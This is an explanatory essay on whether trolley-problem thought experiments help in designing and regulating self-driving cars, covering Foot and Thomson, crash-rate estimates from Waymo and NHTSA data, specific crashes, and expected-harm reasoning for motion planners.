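# Trolley cases and self-driving cars: how a thought experiment can mislead engineers, regulators and the public

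## What trolley cases are and how they were applied to self-driving cars

A trolley case is an imagined choice between two actions that would harm different people, with the outcome of each known in advance. In the best-known one, a runaway tram is heading towards five people, and the only way to save them is to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In 1976 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson coined the name "trolley problem" for the resulting question of why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some of these cases and plainly wrong in others.

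Since about 2013, writers on self-driving cars have replaced the tram in trolley cases with a car. In these crash dilemmas, a fatal collision is unavoidable and the car's software determines who dies. Philosophers have tried to resolve the dilemmas, psychologists have used them in surveys, and journalists have often opened articles with them. People disagree about whether the dilemmas help anyone build or regulate a car, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same cases for different purposes.

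### What Foot and Thomson were doing

Foot used the tram case in an argument about abortion. She was examining the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees, even though it would be wrong to aim at it. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and demands that a judge find the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing anybody.

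Double effect explains the difference by what each man aims at, since the judge needs his victim to die and the driver does not. Foot thought another explanation was better. People have a strict duty not to injure others and a weaker duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one person to help others, which the stricter duty forbids.

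Foot needed a case on which double effect and her own account disagree. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Nobody aims at the sixth patient's death, so double effect seems to allow making the gas. Yet making it still seems wrong, as Foot's account implies. The number of people who would live or die stays the same from case to case while some other feature changes. If our judgement changes too, that feature probably matters morally.

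The tram was the easy case in Foot's comparison. William FitzPatrick, in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023), points out that she used it to show that her account of duties could also handle a case where saving the greater number seems right, not to pose a quandary or a special problem for moral theory. She also knew that its certainty was artificial. The man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel, she wrote, and "the certainties postulated by philosophers hardly ever exist" in real life. She set the uncertainty aside because she was writing about abortion, and doctors sometimes do know what will happen, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to traffic.

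Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged Foot's account by changing who acts. The driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing next to a switch. If the bystander throws the switch, he kills one person; if he does nothing, he lets five die but kills nobody. On Foot's account, he should not throw it, because he would be injuring one person to help others. Thomson thought he may throw it. She also thought, as did everyone she asked, that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to the clinic and give his organs to five dying patients. The problem is to explain why the bystander may kill one person to save five when the surgeon may not.

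Thomson's explanation of why the bystander may turn the trolley, while the surgeon may not kill his donor, had two parts. The bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and he does so by turning a trolley, which in itself infringes nobody's rights. In her footbridge case, you are standing above the track beside a very heavy man, and pushing him off would stop the trolley and save the five. Everyone she asked said this would be wrong. On her account, toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. She rejected the explanation that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. To test it, she imagined that the side track looped back to the main one, so that only the body of the man on it would stop the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander would then need the man there, just as the surgeon needs his donor, but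 she argued that an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference.

Thomson later gave up one of the judgements this explanation was meant to fit. In 2008 she argued that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley after all, since few people would turn it onto themselves, and nobody can decently impose on a stranger a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, replied that such a refusal may show a flaw in someone's character without making the act wrong. So specialists have not settled even the switch case.

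In *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays he edited, Lillehammer explains that the trolley problem, as philosophers usually understand it, arises when people judge two cases differently although both involve the same harms. A single tragic choice is not enough. He also recalls Thomson's warning, in her 1976 article, that no one can apply the distinction between killing and letting die in a "mechanical way" to reach conclusions about abortion, euthanasia or scarce medical resources. Neither Thomson nor Foot was predicting tram accidents or writing instructions for tram drivers.

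### How the tram became a car

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) describes how the trolley case is adapted to self-driving cars. The car replaces the trolley, its software replaces the bystander, and a road with a cliff, tunnel wall or row of trees beside it replaces the track. The argument for this substitution is that a human driver in an emergency reacts by instinct, and people forgive a bad reaction, whereas programmers have months to decide what the car should do. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an early essay in The Atlantic, made this point in reply to readers who thought such emergencies too rare to discuss. It argued that programmers must tell the car what to do in every foreseeable situation, so they have to face the choice even if no driver ever does.

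Jason Millar, a philosopher then teaching at Carleton University, presented the most widely read version in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In it, you are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill you. According to Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*, this "tunnel problem" drew hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters.

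Millar mainly asked who should decide. He compared the choice to an end-of-life decision in a hospital, where doctors let the patient decide whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, and he concluded that in many such cases the person in the car should decide rather than the designers. But the same article also invited readers to vote on what the car should do. Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die* reported with some surprise that about 48% of respondents had found the question easy. These respondents disagreed about the answer, since about half of those who chose each option called the question easy.

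Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, added a case about personal features. A car will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old grandmother unless it swerves into one of them. Many people lean towards sparing the girl, but Lin pointed out that the code of ethics of the IEEE, an engineers' association, forbids discrimination by age. He thought programmers would nonetheless have to write formulas that could determine who lives and dies. Goodall, an engineer, was more wary. He accepted that research could start with the trolley problem but argued that it should not end there. Large surveys followed, including the 2016 "social dilemma" study of passengers and pedestrians, and the Moral Machine, an online collection of crash dilemmas whose results appeared in 2018.

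Foot's tram case was useful because it was easy and stood next to a case that people judged differently. Millar wrote that philosophers use tunnel problems precisely because they are so hard to answer, and most popular articles since then have presented one hard case with nothing to compare it to. A reader who agonises over the child and the wall learns that the choice is awful, but not which of its features matters morally. The surveys did vary the cases systematically, but they measured what people prefer, which is a separate question from which moral principle is correct.

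### What counts as a trolley case

The most exact definition for cars comes from a defender of trolley cases. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets four conditions:

1. The car must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
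4. No action can satisfy the interests of all of them.

The tunnel problem meets all four. Millar gives the car only two options, hitting the child or hitting the wall, and each leads to one certain death. The affected parties are the child and the passenger, and the car can save one only by killing the other.

Another of Lin's examples falls just outside the definition. A school bus carrying 28 children and a driver comes round a bend on a cliff road, partly in your lane. Your car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff. Lin supposes that a collision would give each of the 30 people involved, including you, a one-in-three chance of dying. That comes to ten expected deaths, against one certain death if your car drives off the cliff. The scene looks like a trolley case and the stakes are similar, but it fails the second condition because nobody knows how many people, if any, the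 collision would kill. To reach a verdict, someone has to compare a chance of many deaths with the certainty of one, which the tunnel problem doesn't require.

### How a self-driving car works

A self-driving car works in a loop. Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply data about the surroundings. Software identifies objects in the data, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a plastic bag, and estimates each one's position and speed. It then predicts where the moving objects are likely to be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The motion planner chooses the car's own path and speed. It compares possible paths using a cost function, a formula that scores each path for risk, comfort, legality and progress. The car follows the best-scoring path for a fraction of a second, then the loop runs again with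 new sensor data. Some developers train a single neural network to do most of these steps, but it too keeps revising the path as data come in.

Every stage involves probabilities. In an example of Goodall's, the software is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, gives a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% confident that the car's blind spot is clear. It must then decide whether to change lanes. He also describes a Google patent for a car stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left would bring the light into view but carries a small risk. The software multiplies how bad each event would be by how likely it is. In the patent's illustrative figures, a collision with the truck, rated 5,000 with a probability of 0.01%, adds 0.5 to the penalty for moving, and hitting a pedestrian who runs out, rated 100,000 with a probability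 of 0.001%, adds 1. The software weighs these penalties against the value of seeing the light.

By the time a crash is close, the software running this loop has already made thousands of small choices about speed, following distance and lane position, which strongly influence whether the car ever runs out of better options. No step in the loop corresponds to the tram driver's choice between five men on one track and one man on the other. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* starts from the mathematics of such systems, in particular the partially observable Markov decision process, which models a series of choices made without a full view of the situation. It concludes that many other design choices are far more important morally than the trolley problem.

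### Four uses of a trolley case

A philosopher could use the tunnel problem to test a moral principle, a psychologist to measure what people prefer, an engineer as part of a specification for the car, and a journalist only to show readers what is at stake. Evidence that would justify one use may be worthless for another.

Testing a principle is the use closest to Foot's and Thomson's. Goodall takes the principle that a car should always maximise overall safety and imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Under this principle, the car should hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find that unfair, so either the principle needs revising or the car should ignore helmets. The argument doesn't depend on how often cars meet such pairs of motorcyclists. Lin compares thought experiments to sending spiders into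 orbit to see how they spin webs without gravity, and the fact that spiders don't live in space is no objection to that experiment. Keeling compares thought experiments to the ideal gas law, which helps to explain real gases although no gas is ideal. This analogy holds only up to a point, because physicists can measure real gases to find out where the law fails, but no instrument can check moral judgements. Someone who tests a principle this way therefore needs reasons to trust the judgement about the imagined case and to think that the feature it is based on matters in the same way on a real road.

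Measuring preferences requires knowing who answered, whether the format let them decline or treat the potential victims alike, and whether they would give the same answer to a differently worded question or act on it. The Robohub poll recorded the views of people who read a robotics website and chose to vote. A survey with millions of respondents can still have the same weakness, and even a perfect survey would establish only what people prefer.

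The most ambitious use of trolley cases is to specify what a car should do. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* uses the name "Trolley Optimism" for the view that one should work out the correct action in a trolley case and then program cars to take it. In a democratic variant, the public chooses the action. The philosopher Derek Leben's algorithm, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and selects the action that is best for whoever would be worst off. How often such cases occur matters a great deal for this use, and so does engineering. The sensors must be able to supply the information the rule needs, such as the number of people at risk and their chances of survival, and the rule must not make ordinary driving worse. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to a closely related use, in which developers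 check a decision-making algorithm by its answers to moral dilemmas. He thinks these developers misapply thought experiments because they misunderstand what the dilemmas are for.

For the public, a crash dilemma takes a minute to explain and vividly shows that software will embody somebody's values. Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme* quotes Lin, who calls the trolley problem a "great entry point and teaching tool" for engineers with no background in ethics, but adds that its fame can keep people from considering a wider range of dilemmas. Goodall suspects that reporters use it as a stand-in for subtler decisions that are harder to describe in a short article. The relevant evidence is about whether audiences come away with a better or worse idea of what self-driving cars do.

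An objection can therefore defeat one use of trolley cases without applying to another. If cars almost never face a forced choice between victims, that is a strong reason not to write a specification for such a choice, but it does not affect Goodall's argument about the helmet. If a survey's respondents were mostly young men with an interest in technology, its percentages are in doubt, but this has no bearing on double effect. Similarly, a defence of one use may not support another. Keeling defends trolley cases as a way of finding out which features of an action matter morally, so that engineers and others can take those features into account during design. But he accepts as "decisive" the standard objection to algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs, which is that real cars lack the knowledge and the kind of decision-making such algorithms assume. His defence therefore does not support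 programming trolley verdicts into a car, a use he rejects.

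## How often a car must choose whom to hit

Writers pick trolley cases because they are hard. In the tunnel problem, for example, the car cannot stop in time, because otherwise there would be nothing to vote on. How often a case appears in print depends on how useful or gripping it is, so it doesn't show how often anything like it happens on the road. The base rate, meaning the number of such events per million miles driven, has to come from other evidence.

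Both sides of the debate rely on a view about how often a car must choose whom to hit. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* assumes that self-driving cars will face such dilemmas and calls this the dominant view. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues, dismisses arguments based on the dilemmas as "too contrived to be of practical use", partly on the premise that real cars will hardly ever face them.

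### Four conditions at once

For a crash dilemma to occur on a real road, four things must be true together:

1. Someone will be hurt whatever the car does.
2. The car can still reach at least two different paths.
3. The paths would hurt different people.
4. The car has enough time and control to choose a path and follow it.

Most crashes fail at least one of these conditions. A car rear-ended at a red light usually has no second path. A car sliding on ice may have several paths ahead but can't steer onto any of them. The tunnel problem fails the third condition whenever the car is empty, because driving into the wall hurts nobody. Robotaxis are often empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger.

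The chance of a dilemma is the product of the chances of its conditions, each calculated given the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets one sudden emergency per million miles. Harm is unavoidable in a tenth of these emergencies. In a fifth of those the car can reach two paths, in a tenth of those the paths threaten different people, and in half of those the car has enough time and control to choose. One emergency in a thousand would then be a dilemma, or one dilemma per billion miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there would be roughly 3,300 dilemmas a year if every car drove itself.

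That figure is very sensitive to errors in the four fractions. If each fraction is half its true value, the correct figure is sixteen times larger, about 53,000, and if each is double its true value, the correct figure is about 200. Guessing at the fractions therefore can't show whether dilemmas are common or rare, but it does show why an easily imagined scene may still be very unusual.

### What the robotaxi record contains

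Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. Its safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower than that of human drivers.

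The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars used, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drove most. They also raised the human rate for crashes with any injury, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. They made no such adjustment for serious crashes, so the human rate for those is probably too low. They couldn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

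Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is useful. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) built a separate benchmark. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and none of its crashes was fatal. The mileage still came from Waymo, because no national rule in the United States requires companies to report it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need Waymo's mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot measure crash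 rates. Its results agree with Waymo's on two types of crash that have become less common, those at intersections and those involving a single vehicle.

A low crash rate limits how many dilemmas there can have been, though it doesn't show that dilemmas are rare. A dilemma in which every path led to a serious injury should appear among Waymo's three or so serious crashes. In the tunnel problem, hitting the wall to spare the child would count as a single-vehicle crash. Waymo lists two single-vehicle crashes with an injury, against 72 expected from human drivers, and none in which an airbag went off. It is hard to see how a car could hit a wall hard enough to kill its passenger without setting off an airbag. Staying in the lane and hitting the child would count as a pedestrian crash, and Waymo lists seven of those with injuries, against 93 expected. So at most nine injury crashes in 271 million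 miles fit one of the tunnel problem's two outcomes, and all nine may have had ordinary causes.

This reasoning has gaps. The safety page counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it would leave out a collision between two other cars that a Waymo car caused by swerving. The comparison also covers only surface streets, and dilemmas may be more likely at higher speeds.

In the independent study, Teoh and colleagues analysed 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies, some with a human supervisor on board. The self-driving car was standing still before 429 of the crashes and travelling at 25 miles per hour or more before only 39. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that were more serious, and in 31 of these the Waymo car had nobody inside.

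### How rare is consistent with none

Suppose that none of Waymo's crashes was a dilemma. It doesn't follow that the true rate is zero, since a rare event can easily fail to happen in a limited number of miles. If dilemmas occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

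With *n* at 271.3 million, the bound is about one dilemma per 90 million miles. If the true rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one dilemma.

The quarterly figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) add up to 3.32 trillion miles driven in the United States that year. At one dilemma per 90 million miles, there would be about 36,700 dilemmas a year. The same report estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. The two numbers are close by coincidence, but the comparison shows how weak the bound is. Even 271 million miles without a dilemma are consistent with about as many dilemmas a year as there are road deaths of every kind.

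More driving will tighten the bound, but slowly. At 220 million miles, the bound was one dilemma per 73 million miles, or about 45,000 a year. Lowering it to 1,000 a year would take about ten billion miles without a dilemma, more than 35 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Even then, the bound would hold only for roads like those in the sample.

The number of road deaths gives a better bound on lethal dilemmas. Each lethal dilemma kills at least one person, so today's traffic can't produce more of them than there are road deaths, and it surely produces far fewer. Many drivers die alone after leaving the road, or in collisions that someone could have avoided by braking, slowing down or staying sober. If one road death in a hundred came from a true dilemma, the country would have about 370 lethal dilemmas a year, or one per nine billion miles. The one in a hundred is another guess,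 but this estimate, unlike the mileage bound, starts from a counted total.

Defenders of trolley cases sometimes argue that even rare cases add up over enough driving. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites a calculation by Samuel Schwartz, who estimates that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose only once per 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. Waymo's record doesn't rule out that rate, but Schwartz only assumed it for the sake of argument. In the United States, it would mean about 280 cases a year, and if each killed one person, they would account for less than 1% of road deaths.

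Dilemmas can't be counted directly from the official records. NHTSA's crash reports have no field for them. Teoh and colleagues had to read the descriptions even to work out the type of each crash, and companies had redacted part or all of nearly every description. To identify a dilemma, an investigator would also need to know which other paths the car could have taken and whom each would probably have hurt. The companies may be able to reconstruct this from their sensor logs, but until someone does, the zero in the calculation above is an assumption.

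### Three crashes against the conditions

Investigators have examined a few crashes closely enough to compare them with the four conditions. Teoh and colleagues single out two that damaged public confidence and ended the companies' self-driving programmes.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres from the point of impact, several times the distance it needed to stop. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it lost the history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The human operator, who was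 supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. The crash fails the first condition, because braking would have prevented it, and the third, because no other path required hurting someone else.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. Some harm may have been unavoidable at that moment, which brings the crash closer to a trolley case, but nothing suggests that the car was choosing between her and another person. Much of the public anger concerned what the car did next. Having stopped, it mistook the collision for an impact on its side and failed to recognise that there was a person underneath. It then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Staying where it was would have spared her the dragging without harming anyone else.

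In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. On that account, the car may have been unable to avoid the child, which would meet the first condition. But hard braking was the best choice for the child and put nobody else in comparable danger. The remaining dispute is about how fast a car should pass a school when parked vehicles could be hiding children, and this car chose its speed before anyone was in its way.

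These three famous crashes aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often dilemmas occur. They do show that a crash that looks like a trolley case can have quite different causes. Someone who considered only the last second of the Tempe crash might have asked whether the car should have swerved. The NTSB's account starts several seconds earlier, when the car still had plenty of room.

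### Whether a car can have both control and a dilemma

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the conditions for such a choice may be incompatible, given how cars and traffic work, though he accepts that the question is partly empirical. In Keeling's summary, a car moving fast enough to face a dilemma is unlikely to have the control to choose, and at speeds low enough for a meaningful choice it is unlikely to face one. Himmelreich adds that if a car can't avoid a crash because its brakes or sensors have failed, it has probably also lost some of its ability to choose whom to hit.

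A rough calculation shows where the conflict is strongest. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car on a dry road. The car reacts in 0.2 seconds and can then either brake at 0.8 g (0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity) or move sideways at 0.5 g. It must move two metres sideways to miss her. The table compares the distance the car needs to stop with the distance it needs to get around her. The last column gives the speed at which it would hit her if it braked at the shortest distance from which it could still swerve around her.

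| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve two metres | Impact speed if it brakes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 12 m | None; it stops in time |
| 45 mph | 30 m | 22 m | About 25 mph |
| 60 mph | 51 m | 30 m | About 41 mph |

At 25 miles per hour, any car with room to swerve also has room to stop, so this pedestrian can't create a dilemma. Under these assumptions, swerving has an advantage over braking only above about 32 miles per hour. At 45, the pedestrian has to appear between 22 and 30 metres ahead for a dilemma to arise, and the car can still brake to a speed that most pedestrians survive, unlike in the tunnel problem, where either choice means certain death. At 60, the stakes are more equal, but people seldom walk onto roads with that speed limit. Himmelreich's conflict is therefore severe on the city streets where robotaxis have done most of their driving, and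 weaker on fast roads, where the published comparisons are of little use.

In the usual counterexample, which Keeling takes from Goodall, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Its systems are working, so the point about failures coming together doesn't apply. The car may also have time to act. If both vehicles are doing 45 miles per hour and are 40 metres apart, they will meet in about a second. On the assumptions above, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds could move roughly one and a half metres sideways before then, which might turn a head-on collision into a glancing one. A human driver would probably still be reacting. This gives some support to the claim in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that self-driving cars may have some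 control in unavoidable crashes that people lack.

So dilemmas are physically possible, and Himmelreich's argument can't show that none will occur. The bus case is a weaker example of a trolley case. The third condition for a trolley case is only partly met, since the car's passengers are at risk on both paths and the people in the bus on just one. Braking also reduces the force of the collision, and nobody in that second could know who would survive. Real dilemmas seem most likely to arise at high speed, when the car is working properly and someone else causes the problem. They would be rare, and few would be as clear-cut as the tunnel problem.

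### Does rarity make trolley cases irrelevant?

Keeling argues that trolley cases can be relevant to self-driving cars even if the cars never encounter one. He calls the opposing view the "Not Going to Happen Argument". On this view, trolley cases bear on dilemmas in which harm is unavoidable and someone must distribute it, and self-driving cars will not encounter such dilemmas, so trolley cases are irrelevant to how the cars should make decisions. Keeling says this conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise that a type of case is relevant only if cars will actually encounter it. He rejects that premise by pointing out that the ideal gas law is relevant to real gases, although none of them is ideal. Similarly, an imagined case may show how some property of an action affects whether the action is permissible, and real actions can have that property too.

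Keeling illustrates this with a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If so, reducing harm can't be all that matters, because ramming the motorcyclist would cause fewer deaths. The difference between doing harm and allowing it seems to matter as well.

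Keeling aims this example at De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that avoiding harm is the main safety goal for any driver. He reads them as making the stronger claim that only harm affects whether an action is permissible. An engineer can treat avoiding harm as the main goal of a braking system and still refuse to have cars ram motorcyclists. The example is an effective objection to a cost function that only minimises total deaths, but a less effective one to the claim Keeling quotes.

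His general point survives this, because it depends on how often the property occurs, not how often the whole scene does. A car may never meet a skidding motorcyclist, but the difference between doing and allowing harm can come up in simpler situations. A robotaxi waiting at a crossing might be able to pull forward and shield a pedestrian from a driver who has run the light. Whether it should depends partly on how strong its duty to prevent harm is relative to its duty not to cause any. The same argument is harder to make for age. A car has good reason to slow down near children, who are less predictable than adults, but that is a matter of avoiding harm to anyone. Whether a child's life should count for more than an old person's matters mainly when the car must choose between them. If such choices almost never arise, a verdict about them has little bearing on ordinary driving.

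Keeling's reply justifies one of the four uses of trolley cases, testing moral principles, provided that the feature being tested also appears on real roads. It does not justify using the cases to show the public what self-driving cars do, since people may well mistake a vivid case for a common one. The use of trolley cases in surveys does not depend on the reply, because people can have preferences about events that never happen, although a regulator would have less reason to act on those preferences.

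Keeling's argument doesn't justify using trolley cases as specifications either, and he doesn't intend it to. He says that criticising trolley cases for failing to make cars safer is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. The value of a specification depends directly on how often the cases it covers occur. If the rate Schwartz supposes were correct and a perfect rule saved one life in every American case, it would save about 280 people a year, whereas cutting all other road deaths by 1% would save more than 360. The car would also have to detect dilemmas, and every false alarm could make it swerve when it should have braked.

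Developers must still think about such cases, even though they are rare. As Freewheeling points out, a car that never hands control to a human must be able to cope with unusual events, and over trillions of miles some of them will be dilemmas. The car will do something in each, whether or not anybody planned it. Developers can plan for these dilemmas without ranking possible victims, for example by having the car brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane unless another path is clearly safer for everyone.

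## How certainty and a fixed pair of options change the answer

Even when a self-driving car meets one of these rare emergencies, in which any action will probably hurt someone, a similar trolley case may lead to the wrong answer about what the car should do. The trolley case has two options with known outcomes, whereas the car has to estimate the outcomes and usually has more than two options. Accounting for the uncertainty and the extra options can reverse the answer even if moral values stay the same.

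### What a trolley case settles in advance

A trolley case also specifies who is present, and it begins too late for anyone to prevent the emergency. On a real road, it may be uncertain who is present, and there may still be time to prevent the emergency.

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, the philosophers Nyholm and Smids (2016) show how much a short description can leave out. In their example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The collision would kill all five, and the car can avoid it only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. But the car may recognise the type of truck without knowing the weight of its load, which affects how deadly the collision would be. The truck driver might steer back into her lane, or brake half a second before the impact. Even good sensors can only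 estimate how slippery the road is. The passengers' chances depend on their age and health and on whether they are wearing seat belts. The pedestrian might step out of the way.

Some of these unknowns greatly affect the risk of death. Goodall cites research showing that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, and that being drunk doubles a passenger's risk.

The limit of two actions is just as artificial. Goodall points out that in the tunnel problem, the car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, in the hope that the child moves far enough to survive. The story leaves out this option because nobody can know its outcome in advance. Real steering and braking also come in degrees. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), the Google patent about the hidden traffic light, describes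 software that could calculate the risk of moving left by various distances between one millimetre and two metres, then choose the distance that best balances risk and information.

Philosophers leave all this out for a good reason. If a student could answer Foot's tram case by having the driver sound his horn, we would learn nothing from it about duties not to injure people. The simplification becomes a mistake when someone applies the verdict to a real car, which has options the case excludes, such as sounding a horn.

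### Expected harm

The usual way to compare actions with uncertain results is by their expected harm. For each action, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies how bad each would be by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome and *h* is how bad it is. Goodall takes this method from risk management, which people already use for dangers such as floods and radiation, and argues that it suits self-driving cars better than the trolley problem does.

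In his example of the pedestrian and the blind spot, the software's estimates give a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) that there is a pedestrian who will run out, and a 2% chance that something is in the blind spot. Suppose the car would hit her if she ran out and it stayed in its lane, and would hit any vehicle in the blind spot if it changed lanes. Changing lanes would then have the lower expected harm unless hitting the vehicle was more than about 31 times as bad as hitting her.

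Goodall doesn't do this calculation, and assuming that the car would always hit her is too simple, because it could also brake. If braking prevented 99% of those collisions, the chance of hitting her would fall to 0.63%. Changing lanes would then be worth the risk only if hitting her were more than three times as bad as hitting the vehicle. Adding a third option can therefore change the answer more than a fairly large disagreement about values would.

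The patent applies the same method to the car behind the truck. These are four of the risks of moving into the left lane to see the traffic light, with Teller and Lombrozo's illustrative figures:

| What might happen | How bad | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
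| The camera loses other useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Two smaller risks bring the total to 8. Moving would raise the chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%. If knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, the move gains 30. The net score of 22 is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car moves. But if it was planning to turn right at the light, having to find another route lowers the score by 50, and the car stays where it is.

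Hitting a pedestrian is by far the worst event in the table, but it is so unlikely that it adds no more to the total than losing part of the camera's view. A trolley case can't show this, because every outcome in it is certain. The figures also contain moral judgements. Rerouting has a penalty of 50 points and hitting a pedestrian has one of 100,000, so 2,000 detours count as much as one pedestrian struck. Someone has to decide whether such a ratio is right, in this patent or in any motion planner's cost function, and a choice between two deaths gives them little help.

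Goodall also warns against rules that rank harms without accounting for their probabilities. He discusses Gerdes and Thornton's proposal that a car should avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. A car that strictly followed such a ranking might speed up for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if slowing down would make the collision much milder. The ranking doesn't weigh the small chance of avoiding a collision against how much worse the collision would be if the attempt failed. It may still look sensible when each action has one known result.

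### A verdict that reverses

These numbers are invented to show how uncertainty can reverse an answer. Five people stand in a car's lane and one stands beside the lane. In the trolley version, staying in the lane kills the five and swerving kills the one. In the road version, the car can stay in its lane and brake as hard as possible, which leaves each of the five with a 5% risk of death, or it can swerve and hit the one person at a higher speed, with a 50% risk of death.

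| Action | Deaths in the trolley version | Expected deaths in the road version |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 5 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Swerve | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Someone who wants as few deaths as possible should swerve in the trolley version and stay on course in the road version. Staying on course also makes it more likely that nobody dies. If the five risks are independent, that chance is about 77%, compared with 50% for swerving.

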